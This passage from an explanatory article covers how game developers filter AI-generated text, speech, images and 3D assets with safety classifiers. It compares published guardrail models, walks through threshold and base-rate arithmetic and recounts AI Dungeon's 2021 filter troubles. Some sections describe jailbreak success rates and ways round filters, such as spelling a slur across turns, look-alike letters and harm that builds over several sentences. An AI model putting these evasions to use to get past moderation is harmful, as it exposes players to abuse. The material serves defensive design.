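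The Steam game AI Roguelite is much closer to the open end of the scale. Players can talk to characters no writer created. Krafton could list every rifle on Ally's map and give the model a way to look up the facts. AI Roguelite's developer can't prepare such a list for a village that doesn't exist until the player walks into it, and so has to depend far more on the model's training, the prompt and whatever filter checks the result.

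## Filtering text with safety classifiers

Getting a score from a safety classifier is much easier than deciding what counts as bad and how many good replies the developer is willing to block by mistake.

### Building a filter, step by step

A developer who wanted to filter conversations with the guard at the city gates would go through six steps.

1. Write the policy. "No violence" is useless for a guard who carries a sword. A better rule would let him threaten to throw a player in the dungeon but stop him from explaining how to hurt someone in real life.
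2. Label examples. People read a few thousand messages and mark each one as allowed or not allowed.
3. Train a classifier on those examples, or give a general-purpose model the policy and ask it to apply the rules.
4. Score the player's message before the guard's model receives it, and the guard's reply before the player hears it.
5. Set the threshold.
6. Decide what the player gets in place of a blocked reply.

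People often disagree about how to label text. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose labels for a test set, including a five-level severity rating, and then had trained annotators check them. The annotators agreed with the model on 69.9% of user prompts and 63.2% of replies. A developer whose staff can't agree on whether a threat breaks the policy should probably rewrite the policy before training a classifier.

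At step 4, the classifier should receive the player's question along with the reply, because a reply that seems harmless on its own, such as "Of course, friend!", can be dangerous as an answer to some questions.

Step 6 largely determines how much harm a mistaken block does. The guard could fall silent, show an error message, or say a stock line such as "I've no answer for that, traveler." AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model writes the story, generates several replies to each input so that it can deliver another if one fails the filter, normally without the player noticing. But each extra attempt is another chance for a bad reply to get past the filter. If the model wrote three bad replies in a row and the filter had a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 27%, assuming the misses were independent.

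Explanations also matter when a product openly refuses a request. Lan Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about the tools' moderation, according to the University of Chicago. Users complained that the same request could pass once and fail the next time, and that the explanations were too generic to help them fix anything. The researchers recommend warnings instead of outright blocks where possible.

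### Word lists, trained classifiers and models that read the policy

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. A developer can read the list and predict exactly what it will block, but the filter ignores context. A list containing "bomb" would block "How can I not bomb the test at school?", an example in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). It would also miss a cruel remark made of ordinary words.

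*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to search people's messages to chatbots. Long messages produced false flags because they often contained pasted books, fiction or code. A rule that accounted for this context removed 21% to 25% of the flags for sexual content, profanity, insults and threats. Word lists still make sense for the few words that a product would not accept in any context, such as racial slurs in a children's game.

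A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained one for Polish on 26,248 texts. It has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small for a language model. It gives separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, so a developer could let a pirate character swear but block insults against ethnic groups.

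Such classifiers run quickly and use little compute, but they aren't trained on the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they learn it indirectly, from the differences between allowed and forbidden examples. If the developer changes the policy, someone has to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy and the text to check, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. If Epic stopped banning references to alcohol, a developer could delete one line of the policy instead of relabelling thousands of examples. But the reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

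On OpenAI's internal test, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These scores are low partly because an answer counted as correct only if it was right under several policies at once.

Developers can combine a small classifier with a reasoning model. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses the classifier to flag messages that might need checking and the reasoning model to examine them. If the classifier flagged 2% of a game's million daily replies, the reasoning model would check only 20,000. Messages the classifier misses never reach the reasoning model, so the classifier's threshold should be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious.

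Smaller models can now apply written policies too. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*, released in August 2026, has 3.8 billion parameters and answers yes or no to policy questions written in plain language.

### Roblox Guard 1.0

Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0 for its text generation service and has made the model public. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company made it.

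They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 384,233 examples. Most came from public datasets, but about 174,000 were synthetic. To make the synthetic examples, they used one model to generate requests that might lead an AI to break Roblox's policy, three others to generate responses, and further models to label the results.

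The researchers compared the labelling models with GPT-4o, which caught 90.4% of the violations human experts had labelled and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the replies the experts had labelled acceptable. The synthetic training data therefore probably contains a fair number of wrong labels.

Roblox's policy has 25 subcategories, from child exploitation to soliciting donations. To test the classifier, staff tried to provoke violations and collected the prompts and replies. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and at least two had to agree. The test set has 2,873 items according to Roblox, or 2,872 according to the paper, which breaks them down by category. In the paper's breakdown, 1,980 items break no rule. The other 892 include 124 about illegal or regulated goods but only 14 about child exploitation, so one more miss would lower the measured catch rate for child exploitation by seven percentage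 points. Three subcategories, including religious content, have no examples.

Nandwana and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100% that combines the share of bad items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On Roblox's test, Roblox Guard scored 79.6%, GPT-4o 66.3% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 3.5%. Roblox Guard had an advantage because Roblox had trained it on examples written for its own policy. When the researchers left out the synthetic data, its score fell to 20.3%. A developer with unusual rules probably can't rely on public training data either.

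Roblox Guard was still competitive in August 2026. *RealGuard* (2026) compared classifiers on five public sets of AI replies. Roblox Guard averaged an F1 of 81.4%, ahead of a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard at 78.8% and Llama Guard 4 at 64.4%.

Newer models have overtaken Roblox Guard in other ways. Shieldstral is less than half its size and also checks images. FlexGuard rates severity from 0 to 100, while Roblox Guard only labels text as violating or not. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that beat a Qwen3Guard model of the same size by 18 and 61 F1 points on two tests with unfamiliar policies. In August 2026, ROOST, a nonprofit that shares safety tools, announced Roblox's latest open releases. These cover personal data, serious risks in chat, and voice, but do not include a successor to Roblox Guard.

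### A million replies through a filter

The hypothetical game from the first section produces 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 100 are bad. A filter that catches 90% of the bad replies stops 90 and lets 10 through. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 good replies. Only 90 of the 10,089 blocked replies, or 0.9%, are bad.

A better classifier might catch the same 90 with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would block about 1,000 good replies, so roughly 8% of its blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one good reply in 11,000.

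These percentages are low because bad replies are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defense that also stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of all interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. The game's filter has the same error rates, but bad replies are a hundred times rarer than attacks are in that example.

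A block is therefore very weak evidence that a player has done anything wrong. If the game suspended a player after every block, it would make about 111 mistaken suspensions for each one that followed a bad reply. Checking the blocks first would take ten human reviewers, at the earlier rate of 1,000 replies each per day, and nearly all the replies they read would be harmless.

But 10,000 mistaken blocks may be tolerable if the only effect is that the guard says something else. A player who hears 100 replies in an evening would lose one good reply on average.

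### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. It doesn't make a classifier better at telling good replies from bad ones. The table shows how this might look for a hypothetical classifier in the same game.

| Threshold | Bad replies caught | Bad replies that reach players | Good replies blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
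| 0.30 | 97 | 3 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.98 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 29% |

*ConformalGuard* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify emails. Making the classifier more cautious about flagging emails reduced false positives from 4% to 0.8% of legitimate messages but lowered the catch rate by 6.3 percentage points. If the same changes applied to the game, about 32,000 more good replies would get through each day, along with about six more bad ones.

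That trade-off is probably acceptable if the six replies are the guard calling a player an idiot, but not if they sexualize a child. A separate threshold for each category therefore makes sense, low for the worst content and high for rudeness.

Real classifiers can miss many violations at an acceptable false-positive rate. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the company's public classifier for players' voice chat catches 61% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, 39 of the game's 100 bad replies would reach players. However, voice is harder to classify than text, and the next section covers it.

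To aim for a 0.1% false-positive rate, a developer could score 10,000 replies that people have approved and choose a threshold that only ten of them exceed. The sample has to resemble the product's actual output, so the guard's sample should include plenty of threats and insults. *ConformalGuard* recommends repeating the process after any change to the classifier or its prompt. A developer should probably also repeat it after changing the character's model, since the new model's phrasing may differ.

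Because Górski and colleagues tuned their classifier's thresholds on a Polish test set in which 97% of the items involved crime, it flagged every safe text as criminal. Adding safe examples fixed this, but the classifier then caught fewer of the hostile prompts.

Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold for flagging text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a model that reasons before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The scores of a simpler classifier that gave only a label were spread much more evenly. Developers should check how a model's scores are spread before planning to tune its threshold.

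### Tests on unfamiliar data

A high score on a public test can mean very little. On the Polish crime-heavy test, a program that flagged every text for crime and nothing else would score 91% on one common version of F1.

Classifiers may also do well on public tests because their training data contained similar or identical prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, and the most accurate one scored 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones.

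The same model can flag too much text in one evaluation and too little in another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that the share of safe text Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged was much larger than the share of unsafe text they missed. In Young's test, the larger ShieldGemma model flagged only 4% of harmless prompts but missed 68% of harmful ones. A developer who read only one of these evaluations could easily adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

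*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on real chatbot failures instead of invented prompts. The researchers collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had publicly misbehaved, then rewrote the chatbot's side of each to remove the problem. A good filter should flag the original and pass the corrected version. For comparison, they also tested three general-purpose models with a written policy. Here are six of the results.

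| System | Bad conversations caught, out of 68 | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a written policy | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o with a written policy | 61 | 5 |

The comparison somewhat favors the general-purpose models, which were given the researchers' own list of hazards, while most of the other systems checked for their usual categories. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter for hate or sexual content isn't designed to catch. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts of the corrected replies. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a capable model with a suitable policy is worth its extra cost and delay, at least for messages that a cheaper filter flags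 as suspicious.

Results also depend on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrail systems in eight domains, including social media, and found that each system had its own strengths and weaknesses. Azure's service, which did fairly well in the test of real failures, caught at most about 13% of the unsafe items in any part of *Poly-Guard*.

A filter can also become less accurate when the rules it applies are made stricter or looser. Ding and colleagues tested guardrail models under strict, moderate and loose versions of the same policy, choosing a new threshold for each version where possible. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose rules than under the strict ones. A studio that reuses the filter from its children's game in a war game should therefore test it again, even if it adjusts the threshold.

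### Languages other than English

*Bielik Guard* (2026) compared classifiers on prompts from real Polish users. Only 7.82% of the prompts flagged by Meta's small Llama Guard 3 1B were unsafe under its own safety categories. Some multilingual models wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of prompts. The researchers, who had built a rival Polish classifier, labelled only prompts that at least one system had flagged, so they could not measure how many unsafe prompts each system missed.

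Training classifiers in more languages helps. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that a multilingual classifier from Nvidia scored 31% higher than its English predecessor on multilingual tests. A developer still can't assume that the model behind a character will compensate for a weak filter. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested models in several languages and found that their own safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

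### Role-play and fiction

Text in games is hard to filter because ordinary play includes sentences that would be alarming elsewhere, such as the orders to kill that players give PUBG Ally.

In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), people played a fantasy adventure run by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's content filters significantly disrupted the game for some of them, mostly during combat. Fiction writers in the University of Chicago's study complained of similar problems with violent scenes in historical and fantasy stories.

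A filter can interrupt harmless fiction and still miss what users want it to stop. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the companion chatbot service Character.AI, found both problems. A 13-year-old who liked role-playing with mafia bosses wanted to throw more punches before a warning appeared. Other users described adult characters making sexual or romantic advances toward the underage characters they were playing. Raising the filter's threshold for all content would reduce interruptions to fight scenes, but it would also let through more of these advances.

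Mistaken blocks can also affect some groups more than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) warns that classifiers often flag harmless content about marginalized people. A classifier could block some of the most important lines in a game about a refugee family, for example.

A developer can address part of this by stating in the policy which fictional violence is acceptable. A model that reads the policy can apply the exception directly, but a trained classifier needs new examples from the game. Either way, the developer has to test the filter on the product's own fiction, since public tests contain little of it.

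### AI Dungeon's filter of 2021

The company Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. Players typed what their character did, and a model from OpenAI wrote what happened next. Many players wrote sexual stories about adults, and the model sometimes introduced sexual themes that players had not asked for.

By early 2021, some AI Dungeon stories depicted the sexual exploitation of children. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI said its new monitoring system had found them and that the company had asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned players were publishing such stories and began discussing safety with OpenAI. It then had to choose between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked the violence common in adventure games, and it built its own.

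The new filter appeared in April. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it was a blocklist that made many mistakes. Players complained to Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. The age presumably triggered the filter, even though it described a computer.

Latitude, the developer of AI Dungeon, made these mistakes much more harmful by penalizing players for them. The first version banned some players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some bans were wrong. Some players lost their accounts over text the AI had written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that included unsafe material, and it says OpenAI's original model contained such material too.

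Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, the company said it did this to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Players saw this as an invasion of privacy. A player also discovered a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. He analyzed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sexual content.

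Another leak came from labelling examples. On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. Developers who collect private conversations to improve a filter therefore need to control who can read them, including at their suppliers.

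AI Dungeon's Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon Was Changing the Face of AI-Generated Content*. In August 2021, Latitude stopped having people read private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would no longer block the player. Latitude's own models would answer instead, though more slowly. Latitude later changed its main AI provider.

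Today Latitude does not moderate unpublished single-player stories or punish players for them. Its filter applies only to what the AI writes and targets content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. No person reviews the blocks. A false positive now does very little harm to a player, but Latitude has also given up the most direct way to find out what its filter misses in private stories.

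## Checking speech and text as it is being produced

A safety classifier is most accurate when it judges a finished reply, but a language model writes one token at a time and users want to read or hear the reply as it arrives. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), developers must either hold the reply back until the check is finished or show it first and accept an "exposure window" in which unsafe text may already be on the screen.

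At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes four seconds to generate, so even an instant classifier could not judge the whole reply before then.

Some chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, then delete it if it fails a later check. This stops a long set of dangerous instructions from staying on the screen, but the user may already have read or photographed it. If the check was wrong, the chatbot deletes a good answer while the user is reading it.

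Voice systems can't take back what they have said, and they often start speaking before the full response is ready. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes systems that could begin a spoken response before planning all of it. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the voice component starts producing speech from whatever text is available while the language model is still writing the rest.

Holding back the full reply until it has been checked is still the best option when replies are short. A ten-word reply is about 13 tokens, which take about a third of a second to generate at 40 tokens a second. A developer whose characters speak in single short sentences has little reason to use anything more complicated.

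### One step of a streaming check

A streaming check judges part of an output while the model is still generating the rest. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, define one step of it in roughly this way:

(rₜ, aₜ) = f(x, y₁…yₜ)

Here x is the user's message and y₁…yₜ is the reply up to token t. The classifier f returns a judgement rₜ (safe or unsafe) and an action aₜ (continue or block). If a player asks the guard at the city gates about poisons and the guard's reply so far is "Nightshade grows by the", the classifier has to judge that fragment together with the question.

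The developer also decides how often to run the classifier. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks. For such a reply, the classifier runs 160 times if it checks after every token, 16 times if it checks after every chunk, and once if it checks only at the end. Frequent checks can catch harm sooner, but each one could also raise a false alarm. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe reply, the filter would stop 7.7% of safe replies.

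Judging a reply before it is finished is also somewhat less accurate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares published scores on six sets of English replies. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 83.6% when it judges finished replies, while the streaming version of the same size averages 80.4%.

### Judging every token

Token-by-token filters can react fastest, but they often have to classify a fragment that could still turn out to be harmful or harmless. Wang and colleagues give the example of a filter that stops a reply at the word "overdose" when the reply is about preventing one.

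When the token filter in the FreoStream system flags part of a reply, a second copy of the small model predicts roughly how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply, and labels it safe or unsafe. The system blocks the reply only if both the filter and the second copy label it unsafe.

Wang and colleagues tested this on replies from GPT-4o, using four sets of sensitive but harmless requests and four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.20% of the harmless cases, compared with 28.37% for the streaming Qwen3Guard model it was built on. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded also fell, from 17.18% to 12.51%.

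But generation continues during the second check, which can involve up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Unless the developer also holds the text back, the player may hear the end of the sentence before the check finishes. This makes FreoStream better suited to reducing false alarms than to keeping live speech safe.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before a filter stops a reply. HaloGuard 2.0, a token filter with 0.8 billion parameters, stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. Requiring a long run of high scores would keep isolated spikes from stopping a reply, but the filter would then miss one-word slurs.

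Lenin and colleagues also found that a token filter can do fairly well on ordinary tests while largely ignoring the reply. They tested an early version of the filter on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because its output depended mostly on the prompt. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so training did little to teach it to detect when a reply turns bad.

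Further training on matched replies raised the filter's average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false positives by 38%. The finished filter still missed 30.1% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest, one of the six test sets.

When one chip checks 64 replies at once, the filter takes 23.7 milliseconds to check one token from each reply. Lenin and colleagues divide that time by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply. A model writing 40 tokens a second produces one every 25 milliseconds, so the filter would only just keep up.

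### Releasing one checked sentence at a time

SentGuard waits for a complete sentence before checking it. The model writes the first sentence into a hidden buffer, and the filter checks it while the model writes the second. If the first passes, the user sees it, and the filter then checks the first two sentences together.

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard on five sets of replies. It flagged 90.5% of the unsafe replies within their first two sentences, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones at some point. The false alarm rate varied between test sets, reaching 15.2% on one called Safe-RLHF.

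The 90.5% figure somewhat overstates the protection. If a reply's first sentence is harmful and SentGuard flags the reply only after reading the second, that counts as a success in the test, even though the user has already seen the harmful sentence. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, where harm often builds up gradually, SentGuard caught 54.55% of unsafe replies at the first sentence and 89.75% by the second.

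The filter adds little delay because it checks each sentence while the model writes the next. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing for all 16 would make the reply take 576 milliseconds longer. With overlap, only the last check adds delay, as long as the model takes longer to write a sentence than the filter takes to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes sentences faster than the filter can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying finished replies in a simulation, so delays could be longer on a busy server.

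A sentence filter's accuracy seems to depend on where the chunks end. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retrained SentGuard and ran it every ten tokens instead of at sentence ends. On one test set, its F1 was 92.5% for finished replies but 82.9% when streaming. On three other sets, where it ran at sentence ends, its streaming score was slightly higher than its score on finished replies. A developer who uses a sentence filter should therefore avoid cutting sentences into pieces to save time.

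### Predicting the rest of the reply

Kavumba and colleagues trained their system, StreamGuard, to estimate from a partial reply how harmful the rest is likely to be. For each partial reply in training, four language models wrote four continuations each. Another model scored all 16 for harm, and the average score became the target for that partial reply. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. In use, StreamGuard estimates this average without writing any continuations.

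StreamGuard can stop a sentence that begins like bomb-making instructions before it contains any. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest version intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. The streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size missed 7.9%. StreamGuard also wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless replies chosen because they resembled unsafe ones. The filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

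Flagging unsafe content by the end of a sentence is soon enough only if the product holds the sentence back until then. If words appear one by one, the user may read nearly all of the sentence before it is flagged. StreamGuard therefore works better with a sentence buffer than as a replacement for one.

Prediction also penalizes replies for content they may never include. For example, a villain who begins "There are many ways to kill a king" might not go on to name any. The four models that wrote the continuations were general-purpose assistants, and may have continued a line differently than a game writer would. A studio could repeat the training with continuations from its own characters, at some expense.

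### Reading the model's internal signals

Each of these filters is a separate model that reads the text from scratch. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) instead attaches a small classifier to the model writing the reply. As that model processes each token, its layers compute lists of numbers that represent the text so far. PGuard combines the lists from several layers into a risk score for each category of harm. The version with the best results on text replies also keeps a running summary of earlier tokens.

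PGuard adds little computation because the model writing the text has already done most of what the check needs. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced the amount of text the server could produce by 0.82% to 2.26%. Its best average F1 on eight sets of text replies was 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for a full-reply version of Qwen3Guard and 83.0% for a streaming version.

When PGuard detected an unsafe reply, it did so within the first tenth of the reply's length 86.3% of the time. That figure excludes the unsafe replies it missed. Its versions stopped 0.14% to 0.24% of harmless replies in a set of simple instructions, but 4.4% to 5.4% in a set of real chatbot conversations. The false-alarm rate for a game character's replies could therefore be far from any published average.

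To save time, the developer can have PGuard report a score only every ten tokens. The server may then generate up to nine more tokens before the next score, which is enough for a slur, so the product should hold back at least that much text.

Alibaba also had a slower reasoning model recheck the replies that PGuard flagged, which removed some of the false alarms.

The main obstacle is that a studio renting a model through a provider's online service normally can't see the model's internal numbers. Epic could use this design now that it hosts its own models, but it would have to train a new classifier whenever it switched models.

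### Holding back the end of a forbidden phrase

A developer can check for a few fixed phrases without statistical judgement. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter whose rules each contain two text patterns. Before releasing each new chunk, the program checks whether that chunk would complete a pair. If so, the program withholds the chunk and ends the reply.

Suppose the rule forbids "color" and "shape" in the same reply, and the chunks arrive like this:

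1. "color" matches the first pattern for now, because the word may not be finished. The program releases it.
2. "s " turns the word into "colors", which doesn't match. The program releases it.
3. "color " matches for certain, because a space follows the word. The second pattern is still missing, so the program releases it.
4. "shape" completes the pair, and the program withholds it.

Frost compared the filter's decisions with those of a program that rereads the whole text every time. The decisions matched in all 101,653 test cases, however the text was divided. Checking 16,384 characters in chunks of 64 took about 30 milliseconds, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond per chunk.

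This is strong evidence that the filter applies its rules correctly, but no evidence that the rules cover everything harmful. Like a word list, the filter ignores context and misses paraphrases, so it suits the same few words that a word list does, such as slurs. It also misses words in which letters have been replaced with look-alikes. Frost works for the company that makes the filter, and nobody outside the company had repeated the tests.

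### A delay budget for speech

Language models generate text faster than people speak, so a voice product has time to check each sentence before playing it. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence lasts 4.8 seconds. If a check takes 0.2 seconds, the filter can finish checking the next sentence long before the current one ends, so only the first sentence is delayed.

If the guard replies with four such sentences of about 16 tokens each, a model writing 40 tokens a second finishes the first in 0.4 seconds and all four in 1.6 seconds. The times in the table don't include recognizing the player's speech, generating the voice or sending data over the network.

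| Design | Silence before the guard speaks | What the filter has checked by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full reply | 1.8 seconds | All four sentences |
| Release one checked sentence at a time | 0.6 seconds | The first sentence |
| Play a stock opening line, then the full reply | Almost none | Nothing yet, but a person approved the stock line |

In the second design, the guard finishes his first sentence 5.4 seconds after the model starts writing. The model has written the whole reply by 1.6 seconds, and the filter can finish checking it by 1.8. That leaves 3.6 seconds before the second sentence is due. The developer could use that time to run a slower, more accurate classifier on the complete reply, so that only the first sentence goes out before that check is done.

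The stock line removes even that exception. "Halt. Let me look at you." takes about 2.4 seconds to say, longer than the model and filter need for the full reply. Players would soon tire of it, so writers would have to supply a few dozen variations.

These designs assume that the reply exists as text before anyone hears it. When it does, the developer avoids much of the difficulty Roblox faces with its voice classifier, which has to work from recordings of players. But a text check can't tell whether the voice will deliver a harmless line in a mocking accent. Some models generate audio directly, and Yu and colleagues say their method does not yet cover such audio, partly because harm in sound may unfold without clear sentence boundaries.

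### Harm that builds up over several sentences

A filter that checks the reply so far can detect harm that becomes clear only across several sentences, but it can block only the sentences that haven't yet been shown. Suppose a character explains how to make something dangerous in five steps, and the first three could come from a cooking lesson. When the fourth makes the purpose clear, the player already has three of the steps. Predicting where the reply is heading helps only if the earlier steps hint at what is coming. Holding the reply until it is complete would let the filter block all five steps.

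Published tests provide little evidence about this kind of failure. In the set Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, 91% of the replies contained harm in the first sentence. Some early-detection figures may be impressive only because the harm begins so early. A developer could write replies that turn harmful in the third or fourth sentence, pair each with a safe reply to the same question, and count how many harmful sentences reach the player.

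Harm can also build up across several replies. A player might ask the guard for one letter of a slur at a time, so that no single reply contains the word. Holding each reply until it is complete doesn't catch this. The filter has to check recent turns along with the latest message, which takes more computing time and may exceed the length of text it was trained on.

### What the character does when a check fails

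Lenin and colleagues note that once a reply is flagged, the application can stop it, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review. Letting it finish is a poor choice for speech unless the likely harm is mild.

If the failed sentence is still in the buffer, the player may never notice. In the four-sentence example, the model could rewrite the last three sentences and have them checked in 1.4 seconds, so two attempts would fit into the 3.6 seconds available.

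If no attempt passes, the character needs a way to stop that fits the scene. The guard could finish his sentence, hear a horn from the walls and say, "Enough talk. Move along." Stopping between sentences sounds more natural than cutting him off mid-word, and it doesn't leave the player to guess the rest.

The developer should also remove the blocked text from the conversation history and record what the player actually heard. Otherwise the model may return to the blocked subject in its next reply. Game actions should also wait until the filter has passed the whole reply, or the model's structured output could open the gates while the guard tells the player to move along.

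## Images, 3D objects and other assets made live

An asset is any picture, 3D model, sound or other item that a product shows or plays. A developer can hold back a picture for checking more easily than speech, because a partly finished picture is of little use. The added delay is also small. A player who has waited five seconds for a generated painting will barely notice another fifth of a second while a classifier checks it.

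Deciding whether the picture is acceptable can be much harder. A picture of a woman in a bikini can be an advertisement or a form of abuse, depending on who she is and whether she agreed to it.

### Checking the request and the result

A product that edits photographs can check the user's request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. Checking the request takes the least computing power, but its wording may not show whether the edit is harmful. "Put her in a bikini" is harmless if the photograph shows a shop mannequin but abusive if it shows a classmate. A harmless request, such as "a knight after the battle", can also produce a picture of a severed head.

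An image classifier scores the finished picture for categories such as nudity, gore and hate symbols. It also needs to read any text in the picture, or a slur on a T-shirt will get through.

Detecting sexual images of children is especially difficult because most developers can't lawfully collect such images to train a classifier. They may have to combine a nudity score with an estimate of how old the person looks. These estimates are rough, so a cautious developer might block nudity for anyone who looks under 25, which would wrongly block many images of adults. Steam developers don't face this choice because Valve bans adult-only sexual content generated live.

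A classifier cannot detect whether a real person has consented to a sexual image of them. A developer can require proof of consent or refuse to make sexual images of any real person, which is simpler to enforce.

### Matching against known illegal images

Platforms also compare pictures with databases of known child sexual abuse material. They compare hashes, short codes calculated from each picture, so a company can check for a match without keeping the illegal images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children shares such hashes with companies.

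One simple kind of hash works like this:

1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. It compares each square with the one to its right and records a 1 if the left square is brighter and a 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-digit code.
3. It counts how many digits differ from each code in the database.

A resized copy of a known picture might differ in three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The platform could treat any picture that differs in eight or fewer digits as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many platforms use, is more elaborate but also looks for copies of known images.

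A newly generated image isn't a copy of anything in the database, so its code will usually be no closer to the listed ones than an unrelated photo's would be. Allowing more differences wouldn't help much, because the program would start matching unrelated photos too. Matching is therefore nearly useless for checking new images. It can still stop someone from uploading a known abuse image for editing, and it can stop others from posting copies of a generated image once a person has identified it as harmful.

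### Looking at a 3D object from several sides

In March 2025, Roblox released Cube, a model that generates 3D objects from written requests, including while a game is running (Roblox, 2025). Roblox applies text filtering, image review and asset review to its generators' inputs and outputs, but does not explain in its rules how the asset review works.

A 3D object needs more checking than a picture because players can walk around it. A generated shield could be plain on the front and have a swastika on the back. The usual solution is to take pictures of the object from several angles and run an image classifier on each one. Six views would cover the front, back, sides, top and bottom, but could miss a message on the inside of a box.

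Checking more views of an object raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking a streamed reply more often does. The developer can also check the flat image that wraps around the object, where small lettering may be easier to see.

Checking each object separately will not catch offensive combinations. For example, players can arrange harmless blocks into an offensive symbol.

### Objects that do things

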